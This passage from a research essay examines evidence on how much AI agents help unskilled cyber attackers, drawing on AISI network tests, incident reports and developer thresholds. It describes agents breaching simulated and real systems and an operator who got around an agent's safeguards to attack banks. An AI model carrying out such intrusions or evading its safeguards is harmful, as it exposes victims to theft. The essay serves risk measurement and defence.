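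The test supports a narrower claim about what the agent can do with very little direction. It had no novice participants and no control group, so it did not measure uplift. The operators were researchers who knew every challenge had a solution. They could also recognise a hung process, which a beginner might mistake for slow progress or failure. The targets were practice systems with no defenders.

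One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to organisations that only partly clean up after a break-in. It also means that at least one solution probably cost less than it would have on a fresh copy of the target. This does little to weaken the main result, because the earlier progress was also an AI model's work.

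Some evidence suggests that agents can get into real systems too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into live systems while undergoing security tests. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### AISI's practice networks

AISI tests agents on whole simulated networks, where they have to chain many steps together and recover from failures. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about six hours.

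Raising the agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and doing so required no particular technical skill. An unskilled attacker with money or stolen access keys could therefore make up for some of their lack of skill.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in May that a later version finished it in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

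AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network that imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

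The newer Astra model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so we can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time on this network. Its success rate on other networks could be quite different.

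Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains several limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter ones, so an unskilled attacker using the public version would first have to get past them. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no login details, they in effect started with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

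### The case for active defenders

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Such a team could make a large difference to a long attack. If an agent would always complete a 32-step attack without interference, but defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and removing it at each step, it would finish only 19 per cent of the time. An attacker who tried five such networks would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing the attack on at least one.

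AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives some idea of what monitoring would catch. AISI used agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud platform. One model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

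How a victim monitors its systems could therefore matter as much as which model the attacker uses. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its networks, as Sperisen and colleagues also recommend. Until results from defended networks are available, the existing tests are probably a better guide to attacks on small organisations, many of which have nobody watching their systems, than to attacks on banks.

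### What uplift means when the agent does the work

In a trial of chatbots, the result depends on how well each person uses the advice. When an agent does nearly all the work, people's results with AI depend much more on whether they can get it running. In simplified form:

uplift = s × a − b

Here *s* is a person's chance of setting up the agent and giving it a usable goal, *a* is the agent's chance of success once it is running, and *b* is the person's chance of success without AI. The formula assumes that someone who cannot set up the agent gives up.

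Suppose a beginner has a 50 per cent chance of setting up an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a 2 per cent chance of succeeding alone. The agent raises the beginner's chance of success to 45 per cent, an uplift of 43 percentage points. A perfect agent would add another five points, but a simple installer that raised the chance of setting up the original agent to 90 per cent would add 36. An expert who can always set up the original agent, and who succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone, gains 30 points.

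A test of the agent alone measures *a*. Researchers could measure *s* by giving novices a goal and an ordinary laptop with no agent installed, then counting how many get an agent working. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain what to do.

Good results may also depend on the software around the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a comparison of 18 models by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, 67 points behind Claude Mythos, but it rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen paired it with software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. Beginners can download software of this kind, such as ARTEX.

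Supervising the agent may still be an obstacle. SecurityBrief US reported that weaker teams with AI often got stuck in unproductive loops in the Hack The Box contest, which Hack The Box linked to limited oversight. But oversight can be as simple as telling a stalled agent to keep looking, as one person did in the penetration-testing trial.

Uplift also does not measure how many offenders will choose to use an agent. If an agent could raise the success rate of 10,000 unskilled offenders by 43 percentage points but only 2 per cent of them used it, about 86 more would succeed. If 40 per cent used it, about 1,720 more would succeed. A trial cannot measure this choice because the researchers decide who gets the AI.

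### Unskilled offenders with agents in 2026

A few unskilled offenders do seem to have started using agents. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a beginner had breached 14 companies using AI agents for the legwork. The hacker also left serious flaws in his own work.

The most detailed case from the second half of the year is a campaign that the security firm SOCRadar described on 20 November. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* reports that a French-speaking operator with almost no technical skill used an AI agent to attack more than 50 banks, insurers and town halls over nine days. After the operator got around its safeguards, the agent wrote the programs that scanned targets, exploited their weaknesses and copied out data. SOCRadar found the operator's instructions and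 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an open server.

This is better evidence than most, because investigators could see what the operator asked for. The stolen data shows that some of the attacks worked, although 50 is the number of targets, not break-ins. The operator typed 1,801 orders, or about 200 a day, and the agent sent its model only about three requests for each one. An unskilled but persistent person kept this campaign going, whereas the agents in one ARTEX campaign had needed no instructions after setup.

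Two other cases are weaker evidence about beginners. In October, researchers described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that they put the cost at about $5,000. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) could describe either a skilled hacker or an unskilled one whose agents did sophisticated work.

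In July, Japanese police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of attacking an anime streaming service using a program he had developed with ChatGPT's help, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Watan's *مراهق ياباني يستغل ChatGPT* (2026). He could have done this without an agent, and he may already have been a good programmer.

Careless offenders are also easier to study. Investigators learned so much about the SOCRadar case and the earlier firewall campaign because the attacker in each left a server open. Skilled attackers make that mistake less often, so published cases probably overstate the share of agent users who are beginners. These cases also leave out beginners who tried an agent and failed.

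Broader evidence suggests that take-up was still limited. In their update to July, Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding had spread widely on the forums but worked well only for people who were already skilled. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. That would be true even if only experienced attackers used AI.

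Martin reported that, by late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. If many beginners had been using agents successfully over the summer, attacks would probably have risen, although the extra patching may have stopped some. Researchers described the October and November campaigns after that report, so a rise in the autumn remains possible.

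## How the evidence can be combined

One way to combine this evidence is triangulation, which means answering one question with several methods whose likely errors differ. Epidemiologists, for example, cannot randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so they compare several imperfect kinds of study. Counting the studies for and against would be a poor way to combine the evidence here, because the studies measure different things and some share the same errors.

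### Why agreement between methods counts for more

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, trace the term "triangulation" to surveying, where people calculate a distance they cannot measure from distances they can. They distinguish triangulation from repeating the same kind of study. Repetition reduces errors due to chance, but a flaw in the design affects every repeat. Suppose a flaw gives a study a 30 per cent chance of pointing to the wrong answer. Three studies that share the flaw completely will all be wrong 30 per cent of the time, whereas three studies with unrelated flaws of that size will all be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

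Lawlor and colleagues set five minimum conditions:

1. Researchers compare at least two approaches whose main errors are different and unrelated.
2. All the approaches address the same question about cause and effect.
3. The comparison allows for when people were exposed to the supposed cause, and for how long.
4. Researchers state the main sources of error in each approach.
5. Where possible, they also state which way each error would push the result, and they include approaches with errors in opposite directions.

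Lawlor and colleagues give the example of blood pressure and heart disease. Long-term observational studies, drug trials and a genetic study all linked lower blood pressure to less heart disease. The genetic study found the largest effect and the drug trials the smallest. Lawlor and colleagues judged that the likely errors would exaggerate the effect in the observational studies and the drug trials but hardly alter the genetic result, so errors alone should have produced a different order. The length of exposure explained the results better. It averaged about 5 years in the drug trials, 13 years in the observational studies and 55 years in the genetic study, where exposure was longest because people carry their genes from birth.

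A volunteer who has a chatbot for eight hours may gain a different amount from it than an offender who has used the same model for a year, so studies of the two could reach different results and both be right.

Studies that look different can also have the same error. Security firms have a commercial reason to exaggerate AI crime and academic researchers do not, but both rely largely on what criminals choose to post, so both would miss people who keep quiet.

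*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* treats triangulation mainly as something researchers plan in advance. They choose complementary methods, run them together and interpret the results together. The methods can differ in technique, population or how they measure the outcome. Research on AI and unskilled attackers has mostly developed piecemeal. RAND came closest to a planned comparison when Sperisen and colleagues gave an agent the same challenges that people had attempted in the trial.

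### Which way each kind of evidence errs

Combining different kinds of evidence requires a narrower question than whether AI helps criminals. Several existing studies bear on whether the AI available in late 2025 enabled people with little training to break into computer systems when they otherwise could not have. The table shows how each kind of evidence could mislead.

| Evidence | Errors that make AI look less useful to beginners | Errors that make AI look more useful to beginners | Result that would be hardest to explain away |
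|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | Short time limits; one fixed target | Control group has no criminal suppliers | A large gain within hours over people with pre-made tools |
| Agent tests | Limited computing budgets | Researchers run the agent; nobody defends the target | Repeated failure on an undefended network |
| Forum studies | Successful users keep quiet | Sellers and members exaggerate | Many beginners' successes that researchers can check |
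| Incident reports | Investigators often cannot see whether the attacker used AI | Firms publish striking cases; careless beginners leave more records | Few beginners, even among attackers who left full records |
| Provider data | Users of other companies' models are missing | The company selects accounts with detailed records | Few low-skilled users working inside victims' networks |

The results in the last column are harder to dismiss because the likely error would have pushed them the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy network are an example, because the extra access and the lack of a security team should have improved its results. A larger budget might still have helped, since *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no sign that the gains from larger budgets were levelling off.

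The RAND trial and the forum study both suggest that AI gave beginners limited help with hacking in late 2025. Aguirre and colleagues measured performance and Hughes and colleagues read posts, so the main errors in their studies have different sources. But the trial's eight-hour limit and the silence of successful users on the forums would both make AI look less useful than it was. The agreement would be more convincing if one of the studies had been likely to overstate AI's help.

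Anthropic's banned accounts could supply that comparison, because the sample favours people who made progress. Of these accounts, 54 used AI to move between machines inside a network. If only two or three of the 54 belonged to low-skilled users, it would be much harder to argue that the trial and the forum study had missed a large effect. If 30 did, the forum study would seem a poor guide to what beginners were doing.

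The third condition rules out adding RAND's later agent test to this comparison, because the agent used models from 2026.

### What silence on the forums can rule out

An example shows how uptake, uplift and forum posts are related. Its numbers are invented except for the 18-point gain, which comes from novices on the easiest attack chain in the RAND trial.

Suppose 10,000 newcomers join hacking forums in a year. Ten per cent use AI seriously, and it raises their chance of completing a basic attack by 18 percentage points. AI then makes 180 more people capable of a basic attack (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.18). If one in five of them posts about it, there are 36 posts. Now suppose half the newcomers use AI seriously, and agents raise their chance by 80 points. AI then makes 4,000 more people capable (10,000 × 0.50 × 0.80), and at the same rate 800 of them post about it.

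Researchers will not find every post. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of reading any given post and recognising it as a real success. The chance of missing all 36 posts is then 0.99³⁶, or about 70 per cent, while the chance of missing all 800 is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03 per cent.

Bayes' rule turns these figures into a judgement about which case is more likely:

probability of a case after silence = (probability beforehand × chance of silence in that case) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all cases)

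The table applies the rule to someone who starts out thinking that no effect, a small effect and a large effect are equally likely.

| | No effect | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable people | 0 | 180 | 4,000 |
| Posts about it | 0 | 36 | 800 |
| Chance that researchers find none | 100% | 70% | 0.03% |
| Probability beforehand | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability after finding none | 59% | 41% | 0.02% |

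Silence almost rules out the large effect but is only weak evidence about the small one. The small effect starts out as likely as no effect and ends up about 0.7 times as likely. Its probability still rises, because the probability lost by the large effect is shared between the two remaining cases.

This result depends heavily on how thoroughly the researchers search. If each post had a 10 per cent chance of being found, the researchers would miss all 36 only about 2 per cent of the time, so finding none would be good evidence against the small effect too. The result also depends on how willing people are to post. If only one in 500 newly capable people posted, the large effect would produce eight posts, and researchers with a 1 per cent chance of finding each would miss them all 92 per cent of the time.

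A search of criminal communities that finds nothing can be combined with a trial to produce an estimate that neither could give alone. At the original posting and search rates, finding nothing would rule out more than about 1,500 newly capable people, at 95 per cent confidence. If a trial showed that agents gave novices an 80-percentage-point gain, then no more than about 19 per cent of the 10,000 newcomers could have been using agents seriously (1,500 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 0.8). This estimate depends on the posting rate being right.

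### Risk models built on expert opinion

Not all people who gain the ability to attack cause damage, and some cause far more than others. The risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 are meant to trace the whole path from an AI model's abilities to money lost. They cover nine scenarios. At one end of the range, an amateur alters an invoice to divert a payment, and at the other, a state agency steals weapons designs.

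For each scenario, they first estimate the yearly damage without useful AI, using past incidents and published statistics. They divide the attack into steps taken from ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic used to classify its banned accounts. They then estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of completing each step and the damage per successful attack.

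The estimates are tied to two sets of hacking tests. An expert judges how much a model that can solve a particular test problem would help a real attacker. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to do this for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. A computer then drew random values from the ranges and multiplied them, many times over, to produce a range of yearly damage.

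In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was for the amateur with the invoice, the scenario closest to an unskilled attacker. That estimate has weak support because it came only from the simulated experts, and neither set of hacking tests covers deceiving people.

Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success differed by 6 per cent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if two are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 91 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts', and nobody knows which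 group was closer to the truth.

The human experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in more ransomware attackers. Some expected newcomers to work alone with old, publicly available code. Others thought the main obstacle was getting accepted by an established group, which takes money and reputation. One such group, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

The models assume that attackers can get past AI companies' safeguards, and they do not account for defenders improving their protection in response. Both choices make the estimated risk higher. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a capable model.

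### Replacing opinion with data

Murray and colleagues say that controlled uplift studies would ideally measure the figures their experts had to guess, although such studies are costly and cannot cover future models. But trials could supply only some of these figures, and the rest would have to come from field data.

| Factor in the model | Data that could replace opinion | What the data would still miss |
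|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Counts of low-skilled users banned by AI companies; offender interviews | People who run downloaded models and avoid researchers |
| Attempts per attacker | Logs that investigators recover from attackers' servers | Attackers who leave no logs |
| Chance of success | Trials of each step; agent tests on defended networks | Differences between practice systems and real ones |
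| Damage per success | Insurance claims and victims' reports | Attacks that victims do not notice or report |

A trial meant to supply probabilities for such a model should have a separate starting point for each step, because the model uses the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones. If everyone starts at the beginning and most people get stuck there, the trial provides almost no evidence about later steps. Researchers could instead start some participants inside the network with a working password, and others with the data already in front of them.

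The model also needs an assumption about how a trial's result carries over to beginners outside the trial. Suppose AI raises novices' success on a practice system from 20 to 38 per cent, while beginners outside the trial succeed 2 per cent of the time without AI. If the 18-point gain carries over, AI raises their success rate to 20 per cent. If AI instead multiplies their chances by 1.9, as in the trial, the rate rises to only 3.8 per cent. The two answers differ about fivefold, and a trial on one practice system cannot show which assumption is right. Repeating the trial on easier and harder systems would show whether the percentage-point gain or the ratio is more stable.

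It makes sense to measure first whatever would narrow the final estimate most. Suppose experts think AI multiplies the chance of success by between 1.5 and 2, and the number of attackers by between 1 and 5. Together, these would multiply risk by between 1.5 and 10. A perfect trial that put the effect on success at 1.75 would still leave a range of 1.75 to 8.75, while a perfect count that put the effect on the number of attackers at 3 would leave a range of only 4.5 to 6.

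In Murray and colleagues' study, the human experts likewise disagreed more about quantities than about chances of success. But the researchers calculated that, across all nine scenarios, the four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in total risk. Better trials, however precise, would therefore remove only part of that uncertainty.

Field evidence already casts doubt on one of the estimates. The number of attempts was not the largest source of change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Yet in the firewall campaign of early 2026, AI seems to have helped mainly by letting one person or a small group attack hundreds of targets. One campaign cannot establish an average, but logs from other cases could show whether such attackers are unusual.

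### Taking trial tasks from observed misuse

Researchers could base trial tasks on what low-skilled offenders have asked AI to do. An AI company would count the techniques these users asked for, and the researchers would build a practice version of each. Such a trial would be harder to dismiss as unrealistic, and its results would apply to the activities in the company's records.

The trial would need extra tasks from the steps where most attacks fail, because people may rarely request help with those steps, and a sample based only on request frequency could include too few of them. The analysis could then weight the results to match how common each task is.

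The main ethical problem is that the trial would teach novices methods that criminals use. Researchers could screen participants, keep the work on isolated machines and prevent people from taking code home. They could not let anyone attack a real system without the owner's permission, because that would generally be illegal. The company would also have to remove anything that identified its customers or their victims. Publishing the tasks in full could help attackers, so researchers would need to restrict the details to approved readers, as Paskov and colleagues describe.

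### Asking offenders

Interviews could supply the most important missing number in the forum example, the share of successful users who post. Interviewers could ask people what they had tried with AI, whether it had worked, what they would have done without it, and whether they had told anyone.

Researchers can often study forums without asking for consent. Hughes and colleagues relied on British Society of Criminology guidance, which allows research on public online communities without everyone's consent, particularly when the research is about collective patterns. They also altered quotations and did not name the forums. Interviewees would have to consent, and they could put themselves at legal risk by describing a crime. Researchers may be unable to promise that no court will demand their notes, so they would do better not to record names, dates or victims.

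An anonymous survey can offer stronger protection. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals almost nothing about any individual, but the total is still informative:

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

Suppose respondents are asked whether AI has helped them complete an attack they could not have managed alone. If 60 per cent of 200 people answer "yes", the estimated true share is 20 per cent. Protecting privacy in this way makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The survey would still miss people who refused to take part, and some respondents would overestimate how much AI had helped them.

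### Watching prices

Prices provide evidence that does not depend on people's willingness to talk about AI. Hughes and colleagues suggested using the price of fake nude images to track how well safeguards work. Researchers could track the price of custom malware in a similar way, if they could also estimate sales. Prices should fall whether AI lets sellers write malware faster or lets beginners write their own, but sales should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

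Other changes could produce either pattern, so researchers would need to compare malware with a service that AI can hardly affect, such as the rental of criminal servers. Lawlor and colleagues use a similar check, called a negative control, in a study of British children. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at age seven, but their parents were also less likely to report pigeons getting into the home, and the two links were about equally strong. Breastfeeding does not affect whether pigeons get in, so family circumstances probably explained the link with pigeons and could explain the link with obesity too. Similarly, if malware prices fell by 30 per cent while server rental prices fell by 10 per cent, researchers should not attribute the whole 30 per cent to AI.

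Advertised prices may differ from what customers pay, and some sellers deliver nothing. Buying products to check their quality would give money to criminals and could break the law. Recording adverts is safer, but researchers have to estimate sales from reviews and replies, some of which may be fake.

### Learning from releases

New models and safeguards create natural experiments, in which some people encounter a change before others without researchers arranging it. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that found more reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams after the release of ChatGPT. A simple before-and-after comparison like this cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

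A gradual release allows a better comparison:

effect = change among people who get the model early − change among people who get it later

Suppose a company releases a new model to some users early, and attempts to misuse its models for hacking rise by 12 per cent among them and by 5 per cent among everyone else over the same month. The new model may account for about 7 percentage points of the rise among early users. This estimate holds only if the company chose those users for reasons unrelated to hacking. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, so such comparisons need not cost much.

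Offenders can buy or steal accounts with early access, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The company sees attempted misuse but seldom its victims. It could base the comparison on a delay that already exists for technical reasons, but it would be wrong to hold back a finished safeguard just to see how many more crimes occurred. Analysing customers' conversations for research also raises questions of privacy and consent, even if the company already scans them for safety.

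### Sharing provider data

AI companies could answer several of these questions from records they already hold. For example, they could publish a monthly table of how many low-skilled users tried each stage of an attack, how many used an agent, and how many appeared to succeed. They would also need to report how many accounts they had examined and when they changed their detection methods. Otherwise, a rise in reported misuse could simply reflect better detection.

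Combining the evidence would require common definitions, since Anthropic and OpenAI mean different things by a gain in capability. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of US experts, reports that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities or tracking how they change. It also calls for more effective sharing of information about cyber threats.

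Several companies could scramble the names and payment details of their banned users in the same way, and an independent body could then compare the lists. Matching entries would show how many people had moved from one model to another after a ban, without openly revealing who they were. The comparison would be least reliable for offenders who used stolen accounts, and it would miss people who switched to downloaded models.

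Privacy law may restrict such sharing, especially across borders, and the lists will include some legitimate security testers whom a company banned by mistake. Detailed reports could also teach attackers how to avoid detection. One precedent for controlled access is the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which shares its forum archive only with academic researchers whose institutions sign a licence agreement. Companies' records are more sensitive than forum posts because users expected their conversations to be private. Outsiders might therefore receive only totals. An auditor would then need to read a sample of the conversations and check whether the people a company called low-skilled really were.

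## What capability thresholds could take from the evidence

Before each release, an AI developer has to decide whether its new model has reached a capability threshold, even if researchers still disagree about how much AI helps unskilled attackers. How much the trials and field evidence can help with that decision depends partly on how the developer worded the threshold.

### Whose ability counts

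OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

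Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company was still using both levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 provides for regular Risk Reports and outside reviewers. The policy's lower biological threshold has concerned people with basic technical training. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to the additional harm a model could be expected to cause.

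| Threshold | Whose ability counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | People with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | The model, as a way to automate attacks | Existing bottlenecks to larger operations |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | The model working alone | Nothing; the level is absolute |
| Anthropic, lower biological level | People with basic technical training | What they could do without the model |
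| Anthropic, higher biological level | Moderately resourced state programmes | What they could do without the model |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Attackers with low to medium resources | Harm expected without the model |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Attackers in general | Harm expected without the model |

A model's measured uplift can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose novices complete a task 5 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 15 per cent with AI models already on the market and 17 per cent with a new model. OpenAI's biological standard measures uplift against the 2021 tools, so the new model's uplift is 12 percentage points by that standard but 2 points over the models already on the market. A trial that compares a new model only with an existing one therefore cannot show whether the new model is below OpenAI's threshold.

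Trials with novices suit the lower biological thresholds well. They have little bearing on OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which a model can reach by acting on its own. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which a trial alone can't establish because harm also depends on how many attackers use the model and how often they try.

AI help for beginner hackers could fall between OpenAI's capability levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and argues that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. AI helped the human attacker in the firewall campaign in this way.

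OpenAI first judges what a model can do, then whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic instead weighed capabilities and safeguards together. Records of real misuse are closer to Anthropic's combined assessment, because offenders mostly use models with their safeguards on.

### What the law requires

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

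SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the evidence. The law covers expert-level help with biological and similar weapons, but not information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. That exclusion is close to the comparison in a trial whose control group has the internet. For hacking, the law refers to attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a chatbot that coaches a beginner through each step.

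The EU Code is more specific about evidence. It lists uplift studies with human participants among the methods for testing a model, and calls for data on past incidents and monitoring after release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. None of the three specifies how large an uplift has to be before a developer must act.

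### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's two decisions about cybersecurity in the summer of 2026 show what developers do in practice. Both appear in system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical. The model could find vulnerabilities and write pieces of an attack, but in testing it could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself.

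A month later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. It treated the model as possibly Critical while it tested further. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the cyber decision on benchmarks, tests led by the company's own experts, and tests by an outside company, Irregular. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, but OpenAI suspected that the model had partly remembered the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one recalled from its training. OpenAI then built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after the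 model's training data ended, and Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert-led tests were closer to the wording of the threshold. The experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser, though the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

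In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, OpenAI had to weigh two detailed successes of its own against Irregular's failures, and it chose the more cautious rating.

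This evidence did not involve novices or offenders, and the Critical threshold did not require it to. The biological tests in the same card relied on expert opinion to decide what score should cause concern. For a test of predicting how viruses that infect bacteria evolve, OpenAI set that score after comparing it with a simple statistical method and surveying 14 outside experts, and Astra scored well below it. Such a survey can give a reasonable warning level, but it does not show how much more a novice could do with a model that reached that level.

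### A rule for deciding when uplift is large enough

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed a way to turn a trial's result into a decision about a threshold. Their framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, not hacking. Researchers first set the criteria for who may take part. For a biological trial, participants must have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree. They then set the scenario, in which the attack must be intended to cause 100 or more casualties, and the stages that a plan has to cover.

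Experts score the plans without knowing which ones AI helped to write. The main rule counts uplift as material if at least one measure meets both of these conditions, for new plans written with AI and for plans revised with it:

1. The improvement is significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides 5 per cent by the number of comparisons.
2. The improvement is at least 10 per cent of the measure's range.

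Suppose experts score accuracy from 0 to 10 and the researchers make 20 comparisons. To count as material uplift, an improvement then has to be at least 1 point and have no more than a 0.25 per cent probability (5 per cent ÷ 20) of arising by chance if AI had no effect. New plans average 4.0 without AI and 5.3 with it, which passes. Revised plans rise by only 0.6, from 5.0 to 5.6, so they do not show material uplift on this measure even if the rise is statistically significant.

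The second condition prevents a trivial gain from causing alarm just because a trial was very large. But it can also exclude a gain that matters. If experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of success rises from 2 to 8 per cent, the estimate has quadrupled, but the 6-point rise is below the 10-point minimum. A rule for rare and very damaging attacks should therefore include a ratio as well as a difference.

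The correction for multiple comparisons also makes real effects harder to detect. The biological part of Gupta and colleagues' own trial had 49 people who used AI from the start and 90 who wrote a first plan without it. If AI improved scores by half a standard deviation, a single comparison between these groups would have about an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance at the ordinary 5 per cent level. Correcting for 20 comparisons lowers that chance to about 42 per cent. Researchers have several opportunities to find an effect because only one measure has to pass, but that measure must also pass in the revised plans.

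The framework adds three criteria. Experts must rate at least a tenth of the AI's instruction as expert-level, more than 70 per cent of participants' records must contain technical instruction, and the plans' estimated success must exceed a level derived from past attacks. The paper is unclear about how these criteria relate to the main rule. It describes the main rule as governing the decision, but elsewhere requires a model to exceed every criterion. A developer would have to settle this before running a trial, because a model could meet the main rule but not the other criteria.

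The last of the three criteria makes modest use of field evidence. The researchers judge the plans against the success rates of past attempts, but those rates are uncertain because there have been so few attacks.

If applied to hacking, the main rule would not have flagged the novices' result in the RAND trial. Their 18-point gain on the easiest attack chain was large enough but not statistically significant. The margin of error was also too wide to show that the true uplift was below 10 points.

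A better rule would allow three outcomes. The model has exceeded the agreed level if the whole margin of error lies above it, and has not if the whole margin lies below it. If the margin includes the agreed level, the result is undecided, and the developer has to choose what to do without an answer. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it said it could not rule out Critical capability.

### False alarms and missed thresholds

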